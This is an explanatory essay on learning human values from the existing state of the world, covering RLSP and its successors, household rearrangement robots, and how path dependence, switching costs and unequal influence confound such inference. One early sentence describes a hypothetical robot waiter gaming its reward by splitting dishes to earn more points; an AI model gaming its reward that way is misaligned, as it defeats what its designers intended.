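# Path Dependence and Power as Confounders in Learning Values from the Status Quo

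## What does it mean to learn values from the status quo?

An AI system that acts for people has to find out what they want, and it can look for evidence in the world they have already arranged. People tidy rooms, lay out streets and pass laws, and the results may partly reflect what they want. Learning values from the status quo means inferring what people want from the physical, legal and social arrangements in place when the AI begins to observe or act.

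The usual example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019). Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the fragile vase in its way. With no other instruction, the robot would take the shortest route, straight through the vase. But Alice has been moving about in that room for some time, and the vase is still intact. As *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains, if Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she wanted it broken, she certainly would have. The remaining explanation is that she wants it intact, so the robot should go around it.

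The same argument gives much less reason to think that the residents of an imagined city want the motorway through its middle, even if it has been there for fifty years. Alice could have broken the vase with an elbow, whereas removing a motorway takes years of work, a great deal of public money, somewhere else for the traffic to go, and agreement among people who mostly don't know each other. Even if the residents wanted the road gone, it would probably still be there. There is also no single resident to reason about, as there was with Alice, who both lived with the vase and decided its fate. The officials who chose the motorway's route may have lived nowhere near it, and the families beside it may have had no say or may have moved in decades later.

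The motorway is still evidence that someone once wanted it enough to pay for it, and drivers use it every day. But an AI cannot easily tell from this who wanted it, or whether anyone would choose to build it now.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a resident who cares about a vase keeps it whole for a year 95 times in 100, and an indifferent one 20 times in 100. An intact vase is then nearly five times as probable if the resident cares. Suppose also that a motorway survives fifty years in 98 of 100 cities that want it and in 90 of 100 that do not. That ratio is barely above one, so the road's survival is very weak evidence that the city wants it, because the road would probably have survived either way.

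The vase argument also relies on effort as a clue. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that keeping a vase whole takes some care, while dust settles on it whatever Alice wants, so the dust reveals nothing about her preferences. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses the example of a visitor who has never seen a house of cards but still knows not to knock down an elaborate one, because somebody clearly put a lot of effort into it. A motorway takes far more effort to build, but that effort shows only that somebody with the means wanted it, whereas in Alice's room that somebody can only be Alice.

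### Why the evidence is attractive

Machine learning often represents what someone wants with a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. The rule doesn't stop the robot from knocking over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or from splitting one dish into several small ones to earn more points. The person who wrote the rule would object to both but didn't think to say so. In their account, people leave out such preferences because there are so many of them and because the world normally satisfies them already.

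The robot can still see that the wine bottles are standing upright in the cabinet. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that the state of the world is particularly useful for learning what should not change, and that this is exactly what people are likely to forget to specify. A room that someone has lived in reflects many preferences that they would not think to include in an instruction.

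Collecting this evidence also takes no human time. A common alternative is to show a person pairs of video clips of the machine's behaviour and ask which is better. By Lindner and Shah's count, a person has to make 750 such comparisons before a simulated cheetah learns to run forward. The unbroken vase, by contrast, is already there, and an existing algorithm can learn from it in simple simulated rooms.

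A reward function inferred from the current state of the world will tend to favour leaving it that way, which Shah calls a "status quo bias". If Alice's room is a mess, the inferred reward function gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even when Alice has asked it to. This is a small problem in a household, where Alice can repeat her request, but a larger one when the status quo is a parking rule or a ring road and the people it serves worst are not the ones instructing the AI.

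### What an AI could read

The evidence comes in at least three kinds: physical surroundings, rules and institutions, and records of behaviour. They go wrong in somewhat different ways.

The vase is part of the physical surroundings, and so is the carpet in an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). A robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across the carpet, and the carpet is pristine, so people must have been avoiding it. Objects can therefore hold evidence of behaviour that nobody watched, but their state also reflects other things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) explains the placement of household objects by how well an object fits the space, how easy it is to reach, what other objects people use it with, and where people would expect to find it. Only some of these factors are matters of taste, since a kettle may stand by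 the window because the socket is there.

Rules and institutions look more promising, because people usually make them on purpose and in public. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems take some of their guidance from law. They argue that legal rules in a democracy come from processes people accept as legitimate, and are a society's best attempt to turn disagreement into usable directions. Law also often comes with stated reasons. But Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with law as a lower bound, since law covers only a small part of what a community values, and they concede that some law reflects or amplifies existing differences in power. One of their open questions concerns a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak politically to challenge it. An AI that treated such a law as a summary of what the public wants would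 leave out what that minority wants.

Records of behaviour include purchases, journeys, clicks and votes. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Unlike a street plan, a record can often tie an act to a person and a date. But it may still mislead, because people sometimes act on false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) addresses this problem. If someone walks to a restaurant without knowing that it closed last week, the trip does not show that they wanted to visit a closed restaurant. People also choose only from their choice set, the options they could in fact have taken. Taking the bus every day in a town without trains does not show whether someone prefers buses to trains.

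Checking one kind of evidence against another would protect an AI from error less than it might expect in the motorway case. The road exists, the city's official plan includes it, and traffic records show heavy use. These three kinds of evidence are consistent, but it would be a mistake to treat them as independent, because they may all result from one decision made fifty years ago.

### Preferences and values

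A preference here means a person's ranking of outcomes, which may differ from what the person chooses, says or has. Values are what people care about on reflection, and preferences are evidence of them. At midnight, someone may prefer another hour of scrolling to an hour of sleep, but on reflection care much more about being awake for their children in the morning.

AI research often treats values and preferences as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, criticise the field for mostly leaving "values" undefined and using preferences in their place. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise finds that researchers rarely address the difference explicitly. Some of this is deliberate. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that the machine should remain uncertain about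 what they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the wider family of such views "preferentist" and rejects the idea that preferences are fundamental. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also holds that preferences are evidence relevant to alignment, "but they are not its final standard".

The distinction matters here because an AI learning from the status quo makes several inferences, and any of them can be wrong. It infers a choice from the arrangement it sees, a preference from the choice, and a value from the preference. The last inference can fail even in the vase example. Suppose Alice rents the room and the vase belongs to her landlord. She has been careful with it and prefers it whole, but she cares about her deposit, not the vase. The robot would still be right to walk around the vase, but it would be wrong to infer that she values the vase and buy her another one.

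Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Full-Stack Alignment* about observed choices in general, which mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. They note that choosing career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure. Observing more such choices does not show which motive was behind them.

### Lock-in, sunk infrastructure and unequal influence

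The landlord's deposit is a confounder in the loose sense of a cause that the observer's model leaves out. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like evidence about the other. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often because smoking causes both. Social arrangements can have confounders in the strict sense too. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss countries where people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They think people tolerate this as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, while still wanting a fair society. The institutions produce both the practice and much of its acceptance, so the acceptance is weak evidence that people would choose the practice freely.

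History is a large source of such hidden causes. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its earlier steps as well as on present conditions. After a snowfall, the first person to cross a park leaves a track. The next person follows it because packed snow is easier to walk on, and by noon everybody is taking a route that one person picked, perhaps for reasons that don't apply to anyone else. The track is a good guide to where walking is easy, but not to where people would have liked the path to go.

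Path dependence alone does no great harm if people can easily change course, but often they can't. A switching cost is the money, time or effort it would now take to replace an arrangement with an alternative. For example, someone may keep an embarrassing old email address for decades because forty accounts depend on it. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement persists, whether or not anyone prefers it, because switching costs are high or many people would have to switch together. Economists disagree about how often lock-in keeps a clearly worse option in place, so an AI should not assume that an arrangement is locked in just because it is old.

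Sunk infrastructure also distorts the evidence, even when keeping it is a reasonable choice. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. A family may sensibly keep driving a paid-for car that they would never buy today. A city may likewise keep a motorway it would not build now, because the construction money is gone and the city only has to compare upkeep with demolition. Meanwhile, people build warehouses and houses near the road and plan their commutes around it. After a few decades, many residents may truly want to keep it because so much else depends on it, which is different from wanting a city of that shape in the first place.

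Unequal influence is a separate problem, because it would remain even if every arrangement were new and easy to change. A person's or group's influence weight is how much their wishes count in decisions. If four people share a flat that one of them owns, the thermostat is probably set to the owner's liking, and a visitor who took the setting as the household's average preference would misjudge the other three. Alice's room avoids this problem because Alice is the only person in it. Lindner and Shah list as an open question how a robot should learn from a state that one or more other people have shaped.

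Russell regards it as an open question how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people's interests, which depends on how much each person's wishes *should* count. The status quo reflects only how much their wishes *have* counted, and an AI that learns from it without correction will adopt that weighting, though nobody chose it for this purpose. AI researchers have done little direct work on how large the resulting errors are. Most of the evidence comes from economics, political science and urban history, where researchers have long studied why arrangements last and who got to make them.

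## How can an algorithm infer preferences from the state of the world?

In 2019 Shah and colleagues turned the argument about Alice's vase into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). For each of many reward functions that Alice might have, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its current state. It then keeps the reward function that makes this state most probable.

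### Simulating Alice's past

RLSP describes a room by its features, which are facts such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on the carpet. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a state is the weighted sum of its features:

$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top}f(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state of the room, $f(s)$ is the list of its features and $\theta$ is the list of weights the robot has to find. If broken vases have a weight of −5, each one loses Alice five points.

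This requires a model of how Alice behaves. RLSP assumes that she usually takes the best action, but chooses more randomly between actions that are closer in value.

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q_t(s,a';\theta)}$$

The left side is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. $Q_t$ is, roughly, the total reward she can expect from then on if she takes that action. The sum runs over every action $a'$ available to her, so that the probabilities add up to one.

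A robot that had watched Alice could use this model to work out how probable her whole path was under each $\theta$. This robot sees only how things ended up. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could have led there:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

$s_0$ is the state the robot finds, $T$ is the number of steps for which Alice has been acting, and $s_{-T}$ is the state in which she began. $P$ is the probability that the world moves from one state to the next after her action. The product gives the probability of one possible past, and the sum covers every past that ends in the observed room. RLSP then looks for the weights that make this total as large as possible:

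$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)$$

The logarithm makes the calculation easier and doesn't change the answer. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and improves it. For each possible past, it calculates which change to the weights would make that past more probable, then averages these changes, counting the likelier pasts more heavily. Shah and colleagues also used a prior (a starting assumption about which weights are plausible) that favours small weights.

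The sum over pasts makes the vase argument quantitative. If Alice were indifferent to the vase, many of her likely paths would go straight over it. None of those paths could end in the observed room, where the vase is intact, so the algorithm gives broken vases a negative weight.

### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares, small enough for a program to consider every possible state. No humans took part. The researchers chose Alice's starting state, the robot's starting state, and the true reward, then gave the robot an instruction that left out part of that reward. The robot added the weights it had inferred from the room to those in the instruction, and a setting controlled how much the instruction counted.

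They compared RLSP with three simpler approaches. The first robot only followed the instruction. The second was also penalised for any difference between the room's current features and its starting features. The third used relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
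|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
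| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train example shows why penalising change is a poor substitute for knowing what someone wants. The train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalised for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, which did not help explain the state of the room, but gave broken trains a negative weight.

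In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. Alice's basket had been empty and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. The penalties could only discourage actions, so they gave the other robots no reason to pick apples.

The battery test began with two batteries and a train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. By the time the robot arrived, one battery was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery even when its instruction mentioned only the purple door. RLSP also mistakenly inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because either preference would leave the room in almost the same state. The mistake did no harm here, but in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, a robot with the same weights might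 start using them up for no reason.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly take but directly on the robot's route. Her behaviour gave no evidence about the vase, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through it. The inference was reasonable, but acting on it was not, because a weight of zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care or that the robot doesn't know whether she does. RLSP's single best estimate doesn't distinguish between the two. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the whole range of plausible weights, so that a robot could detect its uncertainty and ask Alice. This version was slower and noisier in early trials, and they did not develop it further.

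They did save the vase by giving the robot less information. When the robot no longer knew where Alice had started and treated every starting state as equally likely, some of her possible routes went past the vase, so its survival counted as evidence of her preferences and the robot avoided it. This worked only because the robot considered pasts that had never happened. The same change weakened RLSP's conclusions about the vase in the first room, since many of the added pasts gave Alice no chance to break it.

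Most residents of a city are in Alice's position with most of its streets. They have never had an occasion to change those streets, so their not having done so doesn't show what they want.

### When the robot is wrong about how long Alice has been there

The robot also has to assume a value for $T$, and Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the value is wrong. If the assumed past is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals.

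Assuming too long a past has mixed effects. It strengthens the robot's conclusions about what not to disturb, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that Alice was careful. Suppose an indifferent person has a 2% chance of breaking a vase on any given day and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. An intact vase is then about 1.2 times as probable with the careful person after 10 days, and about seven times as probable after 100 days. A robot that assumes 100 days when only 10 have passed will be far too confident that Alice was careful. This overconfidence did no damage in the gridworlds, since Alice did care about the vase.

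Inferences about what Alice wanted *done* got worse. A robot that thinks she picked only two apples in 100 steps will conclude that she isn't very interested in apples. In the battery test, assuming a past of 100 steps implied that Alice had waited until step 98 to put the battery in the train, which hardly any reward function explains. Even so, a robot with the wrong $T$ did about as well as one that simply followed its instruction, so the error removed the benefit of RLSP but did little other harm.

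The effect on the vase matters for arrangements much older than Alice's room because, under this model, the longer something has survived, the more it seems that people want it. This inference is sound only if someone could have got rid of the thing at every step and the robot's model of the world correctly represents how hard getting rid of it would have been.

### What RLSP assumes

RLSP uses a single $\theta$ for one person, fixed for all $T$ steps, so it cannot represent disagreement between people or a change of mind. The robot also needs to know the dynamics of its environment, meaning how the world changes by itself and in response to each action, and its designers must pick the features by hand. Shah and colleagues called some of these assumptions unrealistic and hoped that later work would relax them.

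Shah has given examples of how such inferences can go wrong. If the robot can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but its model of the dynamics leaves out that dust gathers by itself, it will attribute the dust to Alice and conclude that she wants her vase dusty. RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot that arrives the day before she moves house may infer that she likes a living room full of boxes.

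The model can also miss a preference entirely. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so despite human activity and not because of it, so RLSP would learn nothing about this preference. They thought the problem had limited relevance for household robots but might become important for more capable systems.

The inferred reward favours the observed state, so a robot that starts in that state will usually do nothing if it can. Most of the tests therefore needed an instruction as well, even though it is likely to conflict with the inferred reward. Shah later treated the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot revises as it interacts with the person.

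One remedy Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 was to separate Alice's current task from her background conditions, such as not breaking vases. They thought a robot might do this by modelling the room as the work of several people who have different tasks but share the same background conditions. This model would not cover people who disagree about what to leave alone, such as neighbours who disagree about a motorway.

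### From small grids to simulated bodies

RLSP has to account for every possible past, which is feasible on a small grid but almost nowhere else. In 2021 Lindner and Shah published Deep RLSP, a version for larger environments that samples only some pasts. It trains one neural network to predict which action came just before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. By alternating between the two, it can simulate backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the point it has reached, with Alice acting as the current weights predict, and compares the features along the two paths. If a vase breaks on the forward path but stays whole on the backward path, broken vases get a lower weight.

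Deep RLSP also learns its own features by training a network to compress states into short descriptions and reconstruct the states from them. It learns these features separately from the reward because a single state contains too little information to learn both. If the reward function could take any form, the one that best explained a room would give one point to that exact room and nothing to any other, which wouldn't help a robot decide how to act.

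The tests used simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". The algorithm received between one and fifty states of a body that another program had already trained for a task, and had to infer the task. From one state of a cheetah running forwards, it learned behaviour that scored 4,591 points on average, against 13,236 for the program given the true reward. With ten states, the algorithm's average rose to 6,917.

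Lindner and Shah also tried a much simpler method, which ignored the past and rewarded the robot for keeping the features close to those it had observed. It did surprisingly well, scoring 12,443 points from one state of a cheetah running backwards, while Deep RLSP scored 5,730. Simulating the past worked better in other cases, such as balancing a pendulum, or learning from a single state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, although the researchers could judge success at the cheetah's balancing only by watching videos.

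Using the simple method amounts to assuming that whatever exists is good. The test conditions were nearly ideal for that assumption, because each state came from a single program optimized for a single reward, the data included the speed of every joint, and no part of the cheetah's posture was left over from an earlier purpose. The method's success is therefore a poor guide to how well the assumption would work in a city.

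### The state as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers another way to read a room. It treats many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, including pressing an off switch or correcting a robot's arm. For the state of the world, the options are all the states that Alice could have left behind. The probability that she "chooses" the observed state $s$ is

$$P(s\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar r(s))}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta\,\bar r(s'))}$$

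where $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward over all the pasts that end in $s$, $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option, and the sum covers every state $s'$ in the set. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the different pasts, whereas this version averages their rewards and compares the result with the other states she might have left. The averaging gives an unlikely past as much weight as a likely one.

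This version has the advantage of making the alternatives explicit. To interpret a room, the robot needs a list of the other states Alice might have left it in, and it may get that list wrong because nobody has shown it one. The list is short and fairly obvious for a vase, but it is much less clear which other cities the residents of a city have turned down.

The approach also combines different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. This is valid if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. A robot that did this with the motorway, the city plan and the traffic records would count one old decision three times.

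### Robots that read shelves and cupboards

More recent household robots infer preferences from real or simulated furniture, usually with a large language model. They look for a pattern in where things are and extend it to new objects. Unlike RLSP, they don't simulate how the pattern came about.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 online workers to arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, dressers and other storage. Each person did this six times with different objects. Their system wrote a set of placement rules from five of a person's arrangements, then used those rules and the objects already on the shelves to finish the sixth. It put 59% of the objects where the person had put them. A method that used only the half-filled shelves placed 31% correctly on unfamiliar types of layout, though it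 also lacked a language model's general knowledge. Their system ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, so a current one would probably do better.

Part of the difficulty is that people are not very consistent. The same person may put peanut butter on one shelf today and another tomorrow, and be happy with both. Accidents, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, also easily misled the system.

People differ even more from each other. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae and colleagues had 63 participants arrange the same objects in virtual rooms. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, where 1 means identical, with 0.33 in kitchens and 0.22 in living rooms. The researchers think arrangements overlap more in kitchens because people have less freedom there, since the pans have to go near the stove. If so, a kitchen is easier for a robot to predict but reveals less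 about its owner than a living room does. Some participants gave reasons that were partly or wholly outside the study's four factors, including looks, other people's needs and personal limits such as how high they could reach.

Most of these systems assume that the room they observe is arranged correctly. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested what happens when it isn't. They put one of five displayed objects, or two of ten, on the wrong surface and asked their system, APOLLO, to place the rest. The errors made almost no difference to accuracy, which fell from 35.9% to 35.4% with ten objects on display. But a language model had generated both the "people" and their rooms, and the errors were random, which means they tend to cancel out. If a tall flatmate has instead put everything useful on the top shelf,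 nothing looks misplaced, and the robot will learn a consistent rule that suits only that flatmate.

*OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) relies most heavily on the status quo. Its robot arm photographs shelves from several angles and labels each object by its contents, packaging, orientation and edibility. A language model then works out how the shelves are organised and ranks places for a new object, with no information about any user. In simulation, the placements scored 60–63% for how well they matched their neighbours, compared with 50–53% for a planner that considered only whether the object would fit.

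This is a good measure of whether the robot can continue a pattern, but it doesn't test whether anyone likes the pattern. A program generated the shelves by drawing objects at random, with a bias towards grouping similar ones, so there was no owner whose preferences the robot could satisfy. This hardly matters when placing a jar of mustard, but the same approach would be much riskier for an AI deciding where a new bus depot or waste site fits best, because the AI would tend to put it next to the existing ones.

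### More than one person

As of late 2026, no published method appears to infer the separate preferences of several people from the state of the world alone. Lindner and Shah expected this to require new algorithms, because each person acts under constraints the others impose, and their own model would wrongly attribute the result to one person's preferences. Collin and Ayub train their model separately for each user-environment pair and leave shared homes to future work.

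Some robots keep track of more than one person. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that learn who owns what by recognising people and noting which objects they carry, so that a robot can respect one person's belongings when it helps another. These methods work for a coat or a phone but help less with a shared thermostat, and they require the robot to see the people as well as the room.

Research on groups has made more progress with recorded behaviour. *MA-UITD* (2026) learns a separate reward function for each member of a group from recordings of the whole group's behaviour. Several reward functions can usually explain even one person's behaviour, and the ambiguity is worse with several people. The method therefore aims only to find a set of reward functions that fits the recordings, which may not be the true ones.

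*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides each person's reward into what they want for themselves and how much they care about the others. It shows that some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how altruistic everyone is, unless the observer sees the same people in several groups. An observer who sees only the thermostat setting in a flat shared by four tenants has just one group to learn from and no record of who chose the setting.

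## What goes wrong when history and power are left out of the model?

When RLSP explains the state of a room, it can vary only what Alice wants. A city's arrangements also depend on history, which determines what already stands and what replacing it would cost, and on power, which determines whose wishes count. An AI whose model contains only preferences will attribute the effects of history and power to preferences. How to correct this depends on whether history and power affect only the arrangements or also affect what people want.

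### Rival causes and common causes

Suppose a tenant's wardrobe stands in front of the window. The tenant may like it there, or it may be too heavy to move. The heavier it is, the less its position reveals about the tenant's taste. Weight is a confounder here only in the loose sense, because it is a rival explanation for the wardrobe's position but doesn't affect the tenant's taste. An AI can correct for it by finding out what the wardrobe weighs and adding that missing cause to its model, or it can ask the tenant where they want the wardrobe.

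A motorway may be different, because residents adapt to it, people who like driving move in, and people who hate noise move away. Fifty years later, the road is still there and most residents support it. This is confounding in the strict sense, because building the road led to both its survival and its support, and the two would occur together even if no official had ever listened to a resident. Power can also cause confounding, for example if a newspaper owner with enough influence to get a road built also persuades readers that they need it.

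Asking the residents no longer solves the problem, because their sincere preference for the road may be adaptive, meaning shaped by the options they have had. An AI would have to compare cities with similar histories but different levels of public support to find out whether that support keeps roads standing. To find out what the residents would have wanted without the road, it would have to study similar people who ended up without one for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

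Strict confounding can also affect the ratings that AI companies use to train chatbots. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that people often rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. Training on their ratings could produce a system that treats jargon as suited to the topic when it really suits the experts. The proposed remedy is to estimate preferences separately for experts and everyone else, which works only if each group has some chance of seeing each kind of answer. Cities may not meet this condition, because everyone near a motorway may have lived with it for decades. Randomly assigning questions to people would also remove the confounding, but this isn't possible with motorways.

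Adjusting for every variable that seems relevant would be a mistake. Traditionally, a confounder was roughly any variable associated with both the supposed cause and the effect. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) rejects this definition because adjusting for some such variables adds bias. It proposes that a confounder must belong to a set of variables that together remove bias from the estimated effect, when no smaller subset of them would.

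A careless comparison can mislead. Suppose newspapers write only about motorways that are unpopular or cheap to remove, and that popularity and removal costs are otherwise unrelated. Every popular motorway they cover is then cheap to remove, while some of the unpopular ones are expensive. An AI that studied only these roads might conclude that being popular gets a road demolished.

### What a surviving road shows

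A simple rule, again invented for illustration, makes the effects of history and power easier to compare. Suppose a city keeps arrangement $S$ instead of switching to alternative $A$ whenever

$$\sum_i w_i\,[u_i(A)-u_i(S)]\le C$$

Here $u_i(A)-u_i(S)$ is person $i$'s gain from the change (negative if they would lose), $w_i$ is that person's influence weight, and $C$ is the switching cost in the same units. The rule makes the strong assumption that different people's gains can be added up. It also assumes that the city acts whenever a change is worthwhile.

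Suppose that removing a motorway would make 500 neighbours better off by 6 each and 1,000 drivers worse off by 2 each. The neighbours would gain 3,000 in total and the drivers would lose 2,000, so removal would have a net benefit of 1,000. Whether the motorway is removed depends on the weight given to each group and on the switching cost.

| Situation | Neighbours | Drivers | Weighted total | Switching cost | Result |
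|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, removal is free | 3,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Road goes |
| Neighbours count at 0.3, removal is free | 900 | −2,000 | −1,100 | 0 | Road stays |
| Everyone counts equally, removal is expensive | 3,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Road stays |

An AI would see the same surviving road in the last two situations, but it should give different advice. If removal is expensive, the city is right to keep the road, because it would spend 1,500 to gain 1,000. If removal is free and the city counts the neighbours' interests at 0.3, it passes up a benefit of 1,000 because it gives too little weight to the people who would receive it.

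The road's survival therefore gives only a bound on preferences. With equal weights and a switching cost of 1,500, it shows that removing the road would bring a total benefit of at most 1,500. That is consistent with residents valuing the road highly or with removal bringing a total benefit of 1,400. The higher the switching cost, the less the bound rules out. The bound also applies only to the weighted total, so some residents may strongly want the road removed.

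Keeping a motorway also doesn't imply that residents would choose to build one. If the same residents lived in a town without a motorway, building one would mean a loss of 3,000 for the neighbours and a gain of 2,000 for the drivers, a net loss of 1,000 before construction costs. If everyone counts equally, these residents would keep an existing motorway but not build a new one. An AI comparing the two towns might wrongly conclude that their residents have opposite tastes.

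Unequal influence causes a further problem because the rule depends only on each person's weight multiplied by their gain. Neighbours who would gain 6 each but have a weight of 0.3 affect the decision as much as neighbours who would gain 1.8 each and have a weight of 1. If the city uses the same weights every time, an AI can't tell these cases apart, however many surviving roads it observes. If it assumes equal weights, it will conclude that the neighbours don't much mind the noise.

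Economists have used infrastructure as evidence of what decision-makers want. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) used freeway routes to infer the rule California's highway agency acted as if it followed, and tested whether political factors influenced the agency's choices. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) also had separate evidence of what residents wanted, from a 2008 vote on a California high-speed rail line. Voters' support depended on how much their own area stood to gain economically. The researchers compared the proposed network with alternative designs and inferred that its planners strongly valued political support. To estimate influence weights, an AI would need similar separate evidence of what people want.

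### Why age can mislead

Leaving out switching costs does more damage as an arrangement gets older. Suppose an AI expects a wanted road to survive any given decade with probability 0.95, and an unwanted one with probability 0.6. For a road that has lasted six decades, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^6\approx 16$$

If the AI started with even odds, it is now 94% sure that people want the road.

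But suppose removal is so expensive that an unwanted road actually survives a decade with probability 0.93. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, so sixty years of survival is very weak evidence that the road is wanted, and the AI should be only 53% sure. The road would have to stand for about 1,300 years before the AI should be 94% sure.

RLSP becomes similarly overconfident when it overestimates how long Alice has been in her room. Here, the AI knows the road's age but is wrong about how easily anyone could have removed it. The calculation also treats each decade as a new decision about whether to keep the road. If the city considered removing it only once, the later decades add no evidence.

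The AI can avoid most of this error without knowing the switching cost. If it considers the two survival rates for unwanted roads, 0.6 and 0.93, equally likely, it should average the probability of lasting 60 years under each. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and makes it 68% sure that people want the road. After 120 years it should still be only 72% sure, whereas the AI that ignored switching costs would be more than 99% sure. The ratio stays low because, if removal might be expensive, an unwanted road could easily have lasted that long.

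### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a city will get the switching costs exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in them can distort the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if an algorithm infers a reward function from behaviour using a even slightly wrong model of how the world responds to actions, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be close to the true one. On their scale, where the largest possible error is 1, they could not rule out errors of about 0.5, which they consider very large. The result is relevant to switching costs, which are part of how the world responds to actions, but it concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often such errors occur.

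*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more encouraging results about errors in the model of the person. Under certain assumptions, improving that model steadily improves the inferred reward, and in simulations where those assumptions were likely to hold, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. These results are a good reason to include even a rough estimate of switching costs. But leaving those costs out is not a small error if it lowers the predicted probability that an unwanted road survives a decade to 0.6 when the true probability is 0.93.

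A model that is wrong about what people could have chosen can even infer the opposite of what they prefer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

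In one simulation, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, although the best route stopped short of it and avoided some lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the best route, so it learned a badly wrong reward function. Across randomly generated tests, such mistakes usually didn't change what the robot did. The worst results came when the person's actual options and the robot's model of them each included options the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's model. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst one possible, so it learns the opposite of what they want.

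An AI can make the same mistake about a city. Suppose officials in 1960 asked residents whether a new motorway should go through the park or the market, and the residents chose the park. If the AI assumes they could also have refused the motorway, it will conclude that they wanted one and cared little about the park.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

An AI could also try to learn how decisions come about from the evidence, instead of assuming it. This can change its conclusions considerably. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes someone who goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that they prefer donuts, while one that allows for it gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café.

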